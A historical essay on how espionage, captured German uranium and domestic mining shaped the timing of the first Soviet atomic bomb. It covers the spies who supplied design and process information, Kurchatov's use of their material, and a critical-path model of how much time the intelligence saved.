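# Espionage and Knowledge of Feasibility in Follower Nuclear Programs

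## What a bomb program must know and what it must build

A follower nuclear program is a nuclear weapons program that a state begins or expands after another state has shown, or is close to showing, that the weapon works. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first, RDS-1, a close copy of an American bomb that spies had described to Soviet intelligence. Every nuclear state since has also been a follower, though some got help from partners rather than spies, and some received machinery as well as knowledge. How much time such help saved each country depends largely on whether its first bomb was held up by working out the design or by making the fissile material.

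### Fission and its materials

Atomic bombs and nuclear reactors both get their energy from fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus when a neutron (one of the particles that make up nuclei) strikes it. The splitting nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project*, a controlled reaction supplies heat and power, while an unchecked one causes a huge explosion.

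Few substances can sustain an explosive chain reaction. For weapons, fissile material means plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither can be mined. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which is useless as a bomb's explosive, and less than one percent uranium-235, which a uranium bomb needs. The two are chemically alike and differ only slightly in weight, so enrichment plants separate them by repeating a weak physical process many times. Most enrichment today uses centrifuges; the wartime Americans relied mainly on magnets and on gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas seeps through porous barriers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* defines highly enriched uranium as containing at least 20 percent uranium-235.

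Plutonium is made in reactors, where uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns, through a series of reactions, into plutonium-239. A reactor that a state builds to make it in quantity is called a production reactor. The used fuel contains intensely radioactive by-products as well as plutonium, so operators need a second plant to dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) describes this kind of plant. Whether it uses plutonium or enriched uranium, a country also needs uranium ore, a great deal of electricity, chemical works and people to run them, which together make up its industrial capacity.

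The Americans ended up with one type of bomb for uranium-235 and another for plutonium. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, so that the two together are enough for a runaway chain reaction. An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it is dense enough for the same reaction. The implosion bomb was much harder to design.

### Where the Manhattan Project's effort went

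The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first bombs with British and Canadian help, began officially on 13 August 1942 and tested a bomb 35 months later. It had cost about $2 billion by 1945, or more than $30 billion in 2023 dollars according to the National Park Service.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took the head count from a once-secret personnel report. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. That figure undercounts the people involved, because workers kept leaving: construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, lost about a fifth of its workforce every month. Allowing for turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or one American in 250. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the weapons, barely registers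 on the employment chart, with a couple of thousand people at most. (Other counts run higher, perhaps because the chart covers only contractors' employees.)

The money has the same shape. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down spending to the end of 1945 using figures from the official history:

| Part of the project | Cost, $ million | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
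| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos. K-25, the gaseous diffusion complex at Oak Ridge, alone cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that some 80 percent of the money went to plants for fissile material. It classes nearly three quarters of all spending as "plant" rather than operations, where "plant" probably means construction and other one-off costs. Most of the project's spending, then, went toward building an industry. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that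 "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

A stolen design could still have been valuable even though design made up only 4 percent of the cost, because a cheap task can take as long as an expensive one. Design work at Los Alamos took almost as long as the more expensive parts of the project.

The physicists underestimated the work of designing and building the bomb itself. In *Knowing Machines*, Donald MacKenzie, writing with Graham Spinardi, recounts that Eugene Wigner advised a colleague against joining Los Alamos because he thought the only real difficulty was producing the plutonium. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought the theoretical problems needed about three experienced people and three younger ones. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of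 that growth came from the discovery, in the first half of 1944, that plutonium from reactors differed from the tiny laboratory samples the designers had been studying and would not work in a gun-type bomb. Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun that July and spent the next year making implosion work.

### Five kinds of information

A follower can learn several quite different things from a predecessor, and they do not all travel equally well.

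Feasibility knowledge is knowing that something can be done, without being told how. People can learn this from a test or an attack, with hardly any documents. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener considered it the largest single item of information about the bomb that anyone could make public. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer." The number is a figure of speech. Wiener was also writing about scientists and laboratories, which he considered plentiful enough for other countries to repeat the work within a few years. He did not account for the time needed to build the plants, which is no shorter when the builders are confident that a bomb is possible.

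Knowing that a bomb is feasible plainly matters in the decision to begin a program. News of fission reached the United States around the turn of 1939. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Aaron Dennis describes how the armed services showed little interest in a weapon and a government committee accomplished little, after which three successive panels of the National Academy of Sciences took up the question. The science administrator Vannevar Bush went back to President Roosevelt only when the last panel stated that a bomb was within reach, and Roosevelt gave initial approval in October 1941. Getting to that point took almost as long as the Manhattan Project later took to build the bomb. A government that has seen another country's bomb explode can skip most of this process.

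Knowing which route to take is a further step. In 1942 American officials could not tell which ways of making fissile material would succeed, so they backed five at once. The heavy water plants in the table show what one such hedge cost. Heavy water was the backup in case graphite failed to slow the neutrons in the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the wartime project made little use of the heavy water. A follower that knew the outcome could have skipped those plants and sent their builders elsewhere. The choice of route is strictly a small part of process information, but it can be stated in one sentence and is useful before any plant exists.

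Design information is knowledge of how the weapon is arranged. The general idea was not much of a secret among physicists; new arrivals at Los Alamos heard it in lectures in April 1943. The laboratory added a detailed design that had worked in a test. Drawings, measurements and a written description can convey most of that design, so a single well-placed spy can deliver it.

Process information covers how the materials are made. It can also be written down, but there is far more of it, spread over many sites and trades. Wellerstein points out that before Hiroshima, physicists around the world understood chain reactions and the basic ideas behind reactors and enrichment. The hard parts were the chemistry, metallurgy, engineering and plant construction, which official American accounts left out. A follower with a complete set of plans would still have to build the plant.

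Tacit knowledge is skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey. Dennis gives the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, as an example closer to the bomb. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers about it, yet builders elsewhere often failed unless they had a Berkeley student to help. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to be safe. Because this kind of skill spreads when people move, a state that depends on stolen papers has to develop it again for itself. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that states with successful weapons programs almost never recruited foreigners for them, but often sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home.

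Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a bomb program fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it, which seems about right. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories, who stressed the importance of judgment. One designer had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook and given up. MacKenzie and Spinardi advise caution, because part of this testimony belonged to a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and because the designers worked on highly refined weapons, whereas the physics of a basic bomb is more forgiving. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, also allows that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. In the 1960s, an American laboratory directly tested how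 much of this knowledge is needed to design a bomb, in the Nth Country Experiment.

### The critical path

Time saved is the gap between when a first test happened and when the test would have happened without the information. It can differ greatly from the amount of work that the information made unnecessary.

The reason is that a bomb program does several things at once. One group designs the weapon while another, much larger, makes the material. The critical path is the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date, and speeding up a task that lies off it saves no time. In its simplest form:

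test date = the later of (design ready, material ready) + assembly

Assembly here means everything that needs both a finished design and the material, such as shaping the parts and putting the bomb together.

The American uranium bomb program shows how a shortage of material can cause delay even after the design is finished. The gun design had worked at Hiroshima, but according to Dennis, the United States would not have had enough uranium-235 for another such bomb until January 1946. Further work on the design would not have made that second bomb available any sooner.

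Suppose a country working alone would finish its bomb design 60 months after starting and have enough plutonium after 57. Assembly takes 3 months, so it would test in month 63. If a spy delivers a complete design that saves 24 months of design work, the design is ready in month 36. But the plutonium still arrives in month 57, so the test takes place in month 60. The test comes only 3 months earlier, and the finished design sits unused for the other 21 months.

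Suppose the stolen papers also contain process information, such as a warning that one method of extracting plutonium does not work, and that this gets the program its material 12 months sooner. The table shows the result and two further cases.

| What the country obtains | Design ready | Material ready | Test | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | month 60 | month 57 | month 63 | none |
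| Design only | month 36 | month 57 | month 60 | 3 months |
| Process information only | month 60 | month 45 | month 63 | none |
| Both | month 36 | month 45 | month 48 | 15 months |
| Both, with material 30 months faster | month 36 | month 27 | month 39 | 24 months |

The design alone saves three months and the process information alone saves none, but together they save fifteen. So there is no single correct figure for what the design contributed. It saves fifteen months if the country already has the process information, and three if it doesn't. In the last row, the material is ready so early that the design is again finished last, and any further help with the plants would save no time.

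The starting dates matter just as much. If the country's plants had needed 84 months rather than 57, the stolen design would have saved no time. An estimate for a real program therefore depends on when the design and the material would each have been ready without help, and nobody observed either date. The Soviet test date of August 1949 is certain, but the date without espionage is a reconstruction.

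The model also separates design from material, although the two are partly linked. Los Alamos did not learn that its plutonium gun would fail until reactor-made plutonium arrived, so the design had to wait for the material. A follower with a proven implosion design avoids that delay. It may also be able to move chemists and engineers from the weapon to the plants, so a stolen design could speed up material production a little, though a reactor project can use only so many weapon designers.

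Knowing that a bomb is feasible can change when a program starts in earnest, and the dates when the design and the material are ready both depend on that start. If certainty that the bomb works leads a government to commit itself a year earlier, the test comes a year earlier whether the design or the material takes longer, provided that the country already has the uranium and the builders.

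## What Soviet spies delivered and how it was used

Soviet intelligence collected process and design information from the American and British programs. By the end of 1945 it had a description of the plutonium bomb good enough to build a copy from. The physicists who received these papers had been studying fission since 1939, so the papers were much more useful to them than they would have been to beginners.

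### Soviet physics before the German invasion

Many of the scientists who later built the Soviet bomb came from the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute, which Abram Ioffe directed. Igor Kurchatov, later the bomb project's scientific head, ran its nuclear department and, from 1936, a weekly seminar on the nucleus. Leningrad's Radium Institute had Europe's first cyclotron. Some of the group had trained abroad. Yulii Khariton, later the chief bomb designer, worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge from 1926 to 1928. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) ranks the group's research with the best in the world, although they had little money and their subject had no obvious use.

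After the discovery of fission, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich published calculations of the conditions for a chain reaction. In 1940 Georgi Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without being struck by a neutron. By 1941 Khariton and Zeldovich had also estimated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. According to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), they started from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for the 1940 memorandum that started the British bomb program. Khariton and Zeldovich never published their estimate, because the work stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

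The gaps were mostly in materials. The Soviet Union had hardly any uranium, and its physicists had done little work on enrichment. They also thought uranium-238 was useless for a bomb, because they did not yet know about plutonium. Most of them expected any practical use of atomic energy to be 15 to 20 years away. In 1940, three physicists in Kharkov applied to register uranium as an explosive, but officials ignored them. Khariton later reviewed their design and concluded that it had nothing to do with a real atomic bomb. A. M. Petrosyants, a veteran of the project, claimed in 1995 that without the invasion the Soviet army could have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years. Shamberg attributes this claim to patriotism, and the lack of uranium alone seems enough to rule it out.

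### The first reports and their neglect

In July 1941 a British panel of physicists called the MAUD Committee concluded that a uranium bomb was possible within two or three years. Its report reached Moscow that October. Holloway names the spy as John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister who oversaw the British work. (Shamberg credits a related message, sent from London in September, to the diplomat Donald Maclean, who belonged to the same ring of Cambridge graduates.)

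Lavrenti Beria, who controlled the secret police and foreign intelligence, did nothing with the Cambridge spies' material. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that was years away could not stop them. Beria also suspected a trap because the material looked too good. A KGB officer whose letter appears in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) recalled that Beria feared the enemy wanted to draw the country into huge spending on work with no future. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, which draws on published Soviet documents, says instead that Beria worried about causing a quarrel with Britain. Stalin was also skeptical.

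Secrecy made matters worse because the scientists at the Academy of Sciences had not seen the spies' reports. When the GRU, the military intelligence service, asked the Academy in 1942 whether a nuclear weapon was a realistic prospect, they answered that they had no information on foreign work and thought military use unlikely during the war. Flerov had no secret papers either, but he noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that all three countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in mid-1942 to say so.

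Stalin signed an order to resume uranium research on 28 September 1942. Kurchatov first read the intelligence on 27 November, about thirteen months after the MAUD report had arrived. According to Zhang, Kurchatov wrote his assessment the same day. He judged that the Soviet Union was behind Britain and America in every part of the uranium problem and called for a much larger effort. He also found that a bomb was more feasible than Soviet scientists had believed. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg likewise credit the secret reports with overturning the assumption that such a weapon could not be built in the foreseeable future.

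Even then the project stayed small. The first order had called for an enrichment installation by 1 January 1943, but the Council of People's Commissars' *Report of the Secretariat of Council of the People's Commissars of USSR* (1943) records that in February only a draft of it existed. In April 1944 Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. That September, after reading some 3,000 pages of new intelligence, Kurchatov complained to Beria that the state of the work remained "completely unsatisfactory." In May 1945 he and Beria asked for only about 400 more people. Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority in August 1945, after Hiroshima. For almost four years, then, Moscow had good information but too small a program to use most of it.

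### The spies

Moscow told its officers in New York to approach a list of American scientists, and they failed with every one. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), the historian John Earl Haynes describes 1941 to 1943 as barren years for the KGB in the United States. Most of its atomic intelligence came from Britain. In 1943 Boris Podolsky, who had written a famous paper on quantum mechanics with Einstein, brought the Soviet embassy a memorandum on gaseous diffusion and asked for a scientific post in the Soviet Union. The KGB lost interest once it was clear that he would not join the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union already had plenty of good theorists, and the KGB wanted people who could report on the practical work of building a bomb.

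Klaus Fuchs was by far the most valuable source. He was a theoretical physicist and communist who had fled from Germany to Britain, and he offered to help Soviet intelligence after joining the British project. In late 1943 the British sent him to New York, where he worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study from the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, describes him as one of three Britons with complete access to that work. He gave the Soviets extensive written figures on the process.

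In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos. The KGB lost contact with him for several months because his courier, an overworked chemist named Harry Gold, had missed some meetings and then did not know where Fuchs had gone. After they met again, Fuchs reported that the plutonium gun had failed because plutonium from a reactor undergoes too much spontaneous fission. Holloway says that this was totally new to Soviet scientists, who had no plutonium to measure. They could understand it at once because two of them had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium. The information saved them from pursuing a design that Los Alamos had worked on for more than a year. Fuchs also supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb, which reached Soviet scientists in the second half of 1945. He returned to Britain in 1946 and continued to report until 1949.

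The evidence on Fuchs is unusually strong for an espionage case. He confessed in 1950, Gold confessed to carrying his papers, and in the 1990s Khariton publicly credited Fuchs with supplying the American design that the first Soviet bomb copied.

Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, learned the purpose of Los Alamos only when he arrived. While on leave in October 1944, he tracked down Soviet intelligence with some effort and volunteered. He handed over an account of the laboratory and its staff, and later material on implosion. Zhang dates the arrival of detailed Los Alamos data on uranium-235 and plutonium to December 1944. Hall may have been the source, since the KGB had not yet regained contact with Fuchs.

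The case against Hall rests mainly on Soviet cables that American codebreakers partly read in the Venona program. The US government kept the cables secret until 1995 and never charged him. The cables are patchy evidence. In one from August 1943 about the bomb project, which the Soviets code-named "Enormous," the NSA marks long runs of code groups as unrecovered.

David Greenglass was an Army machinist at Los Alamos who helped make molds for the implosion bomb's explosive charges. He gave Gold sketches and written descriptions of this work, along with lists of staff and possible recruits. He also testified that he had passed on a diagram of the bomb with an explanation. He pleaded guilty, and Gold's account supports his, though both men were cooperating with prosecutors. The Joint Committee ranked him well below Fuchs but thought his mechanical details might have supplemented what a theorist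 could report.

Shortly before the war ended, Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Montreal, gave a Soviet officer tiny samples of uranium-235 and of uranium-233, another possible bomb material. He also confessed to writing a general report on what he knew about atomic energy. He had visited the project's Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the difficulties that the designers of the Hanford reactors had overcome. He was exposed after Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with about 250 pages of documents. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (Andrews, Andrews and Mason, 2021) rates the intelligence from Canada as less valuable because it was some distance from the design work at Los Alamos. That may undervalue it a little, because the Soviet Union had not yet built a reactor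 and could have gained more from a good report on reactors than from another sketch of the bomb.

Bruno Pontecorvo, Nunn May's colleague in Canada, fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The Joint Committee ranked him second only to Fuchs, partly because it speculated that he had been sending reactor data since 1943. He denied ever passing secrets, and nobody has proved that he did.

George Koval reported to the GRU. He was born in America, earned an engineering degree in Moscow and returned to the United States as a spy. The US Army drafted him and then, by what Haynes calls sheer luck, assigned him to the Manhattan Project. He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a site in Ohio, and was an active source until he left the Army in 1946. The FBI did not learn about him until years later. Much less is clear about the contents of his reports than about where he worked.

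Russell McNutt was a civil engineer who joined Kellex, the company that designed the K-25 diffusion plant, at the urging of his friend Julius Rosenberg. Kellex and the KGB both wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he refused because he had put money into a summer resort in upstate New York. He made trips to the site but worked in the design office, so he did not give the KGB a source inside the plant.

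Oscar Seborer, an Army engineer at Los Alamos, was the fourth known Soviet spy there. Haynes and Harvey Klehr identified him only in 2019. He is listed last because no account of what he delivered has come to light, not because his material was poor.

In 1951 the Joint Committee listed Fuchs, Nunn May and Greenglass as having definitely passed atomic secrets. It missed Hall, Koval, McNutt and Seborer, so American estimates from that time of how much the Soviets had learned were based on fewer than half of the spies named here.

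### What the papers covered

In July 1943 Kurchatov reviewed 237 American reports for Mikhail Pervukhin, the deputy premier who supervised the project day to day, and sorted them by subject. His counts by subject do not add up to 237, so they show the proportions only roughly. Many of the reports concerned materials, including the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and few concerned the bomb itself, partly because Los Alamos had opened only that spring.

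It is unclear who supplied these reports. Haynes counts almost no productive KGB sources in the United States at the time. American papers could have come through Britain, but Andrews and colleagues recount that the Americans had cut off most cooperation with the British in December 1942, except on isotope separation. Some of the material may have come from a spy whom historians have not identified.

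Kurchatov also wrote out what he wanted next. He asked for more on the chemistry of uranium, especially its oxides and the gas that diffusion plants use. From the published documents, Zhang traces how the reports changed Soviet plans:

| Subject | What Moscow learned | What Soviet scientists did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | Late 1942 to mid-1943: uranium-238 can become a new element that works as a bomb material | Kurchatov put plutonium among his priorities in July 1943 |
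| Reactors | Early 1943: graphite and heavy water both look workable with ordinary uranium. Mid-1944: drawings, calculations and measurements from the first Chicago reactor | They turned away from their plan for enriched uranium and water |
| Gaseous diffusion | January 1943: Britain and America consider it the best enrichment method | They made it their main method and skipped early experiments |
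| Magnetic enrichment | January 1944: a first mention. April 1945: a fuller account | They began later and succeeded a year later |
| Weapon design | Early 1945: implosion. Late 1945: the full description. 1948: several newer American designs | They copied the tested bomb and continued with a design of their own |

Most of these changes concerned which technical approach to pursue. Before the war, Soviet physicists had settled on a reactor that needed enriched uranium, which the country could not make. Kurchatov was able to drop that plan less than a year after the project began because he learned that ordinary uranium would work with graphite or heavy water. He then also knew which materials to order and which research to cancel.

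Zhang attributes the slower progress of magnetic enrichment to a late start and scarce intelligence. The two causes are hard to separate, since the work started late partly because the first report came late. A one-year gap between two laboratory efforts is also weak evidence of how much time intelligence saved on a factory.

### How Kurchatov used and checked them

Kurchatov was the only scientist who saw all the intelligence, and he could not tell his colleagues where it came from. He suggested promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars, and other physicists then did the work. Some assumed that another Soviet group was studying the same problems, and many credited Kurchatov with remarkable intuition. According to one story told in the Soviet nuclear establishment, when his theorists brought him a new calculation, he would check it against the American papers in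 his safe, then tell the theorists that it was wrong and they should try again.

Khariton and a colleague, Yurii Smirnov, wrote that Kurchatov doubted from the start whether the reports reflected the real course of foreign research, and feared they had been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists. When details about plutonium arrived in 1943, he made his own calculations to check them. By early 1944 his laboratory had independently estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and the result agreed with the intelligence.

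The design of the bomb was harder to check, because nobody in the Soviet Union had the plutonium to try it. Having more than one spy at Los Alamos helped, because Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other and their accounts of the implosion bomb agreed. If the design had been planted, it would have had to reach Moscow through both men without a discrepancy. Greenglass's rougher description was also consistent with theirs. This agreement could show that the Americans really were building such a bomb, but Soviet designers still had to learn how to make one work.

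After the war the effort became more organized. In September 1945 the committee running the project created a special bureau, under the KGB general Pavel Sudoplatov, to translate and process the material. Two months later a Soviet physicist went to Copenhagen to question Niels Bohr, who had advised Los Alamos. In *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning*, Kurchatov (1945) reported that Bohr had given a categorical answer about how the Americans obtained uranium-235, and that it completely satisfied Isaak Kikoin, who led the Soviet diffusion work. By then the United States had published its official account, the Smyth Report, which the Soviets could use as a further check.

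This care used up part of the time that the intelligence saved. Holloway points out that scientists who could not cite a stolen result had to produce it again. They probably still worked faster than they would have without guidance, since Kurchatov could steer them away from dead ends and recognize a correct answer. He told Pervukhin in a memorandum that the material had let his researchers "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. Kurchatov had strong reason to speak well of Beria's agents, but the changes in his plans suggest that he meant it.

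### From the American description to a Soviet bomb

In April 1946 the Soviet government founded a separate weapons laboratory, Design Bureau No. 11 or KB-11, at Sarov, a small town about 400 kilometers from Moscow. Khariton was its chief designer. Officials called the bomb a "rocket engine" in their papers and removed the town from maps. Builders had to put up most of the laboratories and housing first, so research began only in the spring of 1947.

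Khariton and Kurchatov chose to copy the American bomb because it was the safest way to get a working weapon quickly. Khariton later said that any other choice for the first test would have been unacceptable when Soviet-American relations were so tense. Stalin and his aides also wanted a copy because they doubted that Soviet scientists could design a bomb themselves.

The description left the designers much to work out. Shamberg writes that they had intelligence on the nuclear charge but none on the method of detonating it. This seems to conflict with the reports on implosion and Greenglass's sketches. Shamberg probably means the working equipment rather than the principle, because the government's plan of June 1946 assigned several institutes to develop the explosives, the detonators and the firing system. KB-11 had to design the neutron source that starts the chain reaction and determine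 the size of the plutonium core, which it settled in July 1948 after its own experiments. Zeldovich and Khariton also worked out a theory of the explosion, which was needed to judge whether a small departure from the American design would make the bomb fail.

Departures from the American design were unavoidable because Soviet factories had to make the parts from Soviet materials. The papers did not convey the tacit knowledge of the people at Los Alamos who had cast the explosives and assembled the first bombs. Most of the staff at KB-11 did not know the papers existed. They followed general instructions from Khariton and justified each component with their own calculations and tests. Many found out in the 1990s that they had been reproducing an American bomb.

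The work took much longer than planned. The 1946 schedule called for experimental bombs by September 1947. In February 1948 the government admitted that the main components were late, blamed the novelty of the task and unforeseen difficulties, and moved the date to March 1949. The designers solved the last design problems by January 1949, then ran tests until August.

KB-11 thus needed about 33 months from its founding to finish the design of a bomb that Los Alamos had invented, built and tested in about 27 months. The comparison is a little unfair because KB-11 spent its first year waiting for buildings. Its designers also had less reason to hurry than the schedule implied, because the reactor that was to make their plutonium did not start until June 1948. Still, the comparison shows how much work remained after the spies had delivered their information.

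Beria remained distrustful even after the explosion on 29 August 1949. He immediately asked Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946, whether the two explosions had looked the same.

By then KB-11 already had a better design of its own. Its scientists had begun experiments on it in the spring of 1948, although Khariton and Smirnov say that copying the American bomb slowed that work. The scientists reported in 1949 that their design was clearly superior, and they tested it successfully in 1951. The new bomb weighed about half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful.

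## The uranium, reactors and enrichment plants the Soviet Union had to build

In April 1945 the Soviet uranium mines employed 565 people, including builders. In November 1942 the government had ordered the creation of a uranium industry, but its geologists did little prospecting over the next two years. The deposits they knew of were in Soviet Central Asia, in mountains with no roads or housing for workers. According to Shamberg, donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore down from the Pamirs.

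In December 1944, a Moscow institute made the Soviet Union's first ingot of pure uranium metal, weighing a little over a kilogram. Kurchatov wanted about 50 tons for a research reactor, and a production reactor would need several times more. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) puts the uranium available to his laboratory in May 1945 at seven tons of oxide. A few hundred kilograms had come from the United States in 1943 under Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid program. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, let that order through because refusing it would have hinted that the Americans wanted the uranium themselves. He also hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

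Stalin knew that the program lacked uranium. B. N. Chirkov, the secret police colonel who ran the Central Asian mines, recalled Stalin telling him that the country needed a bomb within about five years, and that Kurchatov thought this realistic if he could get the uranium.

### Captured uranium

In May 1945 a group of Soviet physicists arrived in Berlin, in the uniforms of secret police colonels, to look for German nuclear scientists, equipment and uranium. About 40 of the project's scientists went to Germany at one time or another. Since Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, Oleynikov thinks its research must have almost stopped for two months.

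One team found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, in a factory that American aircraft had bombed heavily. Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, the head of Soviet diffusion research, looked for more. Records at a Berlin factory showed that a trading firm had shipped several hundred tons of uranium, but not where. Military counterintelligence arrested one of the firm's managers. He refused to tell the physicists where the uranium was, but overnight he gave the interrogators the name of a town, Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns with that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. In the tenth one they searched, Khariton and Kikoin found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a tannery, in barrels next to barrels of lead.

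Shamberg puts the total taken from Germany at about 100 tons, which would fit either of these finds alone. Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the searchers had brought back 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. His figure is probably more accurate, since he was waiting for the uranium.

The difference matters because the research reactor took about 45 tons of uranium and the first production reactor 150. Uranium oxide is roughly 85 percent uranium by weight, so 300 tons of it could have filled both reactors with some to spare, while 100 tons would have filled the first and about a quarter of the second. Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the project a year. Oleynikov concludes that German resources of all kinds saved up to five years.

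### The mines and the Western attempt to corner ore

The Soviet Union meanwhile opened mines in two regions. Chirkov's enterprise, Combine No. 6, worked the Central Asian deposits and employed more than 18,000 people by the beginning of 1950. Soviet agreements with East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland provided the rest. Shamberg gives the yearly output, in tons of uranium contained in the ore or concentrate:

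| Year | Central Asia | Eastern Europe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 | no figure | 60 | at least 60 |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 275 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 583 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 1,179 |

Eastern Europe supplied about three quarters of the Soviet Union's uranium in 1947 and more than four fifths in 1949. The Soviet Union had access to this uranium because its army had occupied the region. Central Asian ore was so poor that in 1947 the combine processed about 2,700 tons of ore for each ton of uranium.

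Kurchatov estimated that the captured oxide saved a year, which looks about right, if a little high, on a rough check against these figures. By the end of 1946 Eastern Europe had delivered enough uranium for the research reactor, but the metal plant near Moscow did not open its workshop for imported ore until the first half of 1947. Without the captured oxide, the research reactor would have started some time in 1947 instead of December 1946. The production reactor might also have been several months late, since the mines had yielded about 335 tons by the end of 1947 and the plants needed time to process it.

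Five years looks far too long, even if the Soviet Union had received no ore from Eastern Europe either. The Central Asian mines alone had produced about 200 tons by the end of 1948, enough to fill both reactors. With some months added for processing, the production reactor would have started about a year late. This assumes that mining in Central Asia would have continued at the same pace, though the government would surely have sped it up. Oleynikov's figure also covers German scientists and equipment, but it seems to rest on an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build its first bomb.

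To make uranium scarce, the United States and Britain began buying up foreign ore through a joint agency during the war, and they came to control most of the world market. American intelligence officers then relied on this scarcity in their forecasts. Lowenhaupt, who worked in the office that made one of these forecasts, describes it in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. In December 1946 an engineer revealed that a factory at Bitterfeld in East Germany was making the Soviet Union very pure calcium, which can turn uranium compounds into metal. The Soviet order was for 30 tons a month, while American industry outside the atomic program used about five tons a year.

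In June 1947, Lowenhaupt's office inferred from the size of the order that the Soviet Union was building two plutonium reactors. It also judged that the country could not fuel them, because it believed the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. The office gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a single bomb, but the test came four months earlier. By then the mines had produced nearly as much uranium as the office thought the ground held, and in 1950 they produced almost 1,900 tons more. Lowenhaupt admits that the ore estimate was too low. Such estimates also depend on how poor an ore a country is willing to mine. He also admits that nobody in the office had considered that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information.

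The Americans tried to withhold machinery as well. In April 1946 they put vacuum pumps under export control, which stopped a large Soviet order, and the next year they blocked shipments of pumps and special steel to East Germany. Lowenhaupt doubts that anyone can say how much these controls slowed the Soviet program, but they did push Soviet industry to make such equipment itself.

### Six months against twenty-three

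A reactor needs very pure uranium, because small traces of some other elements absorb enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction. The Soviet Union made its reactor metal at Plant No. 12 in Elektrostal, a former munitions works east of Moscow. This is the only step for which Soviet accounts directly compare their speed with that of the United States. They claim that Soviet specialists worked out how to make uranium metal in six months, from June to November 1946, while the Americans took 23 months, from the start of 1941 to November 1942.

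In the Soviet side's favor, Shamberg notes that the first American reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago, used only about 6 tons of uranium metal, while the Soviet research reactor needed six to eight times as much. Fermi was short of metal and filled much of the reactor with uranium oxide instead.

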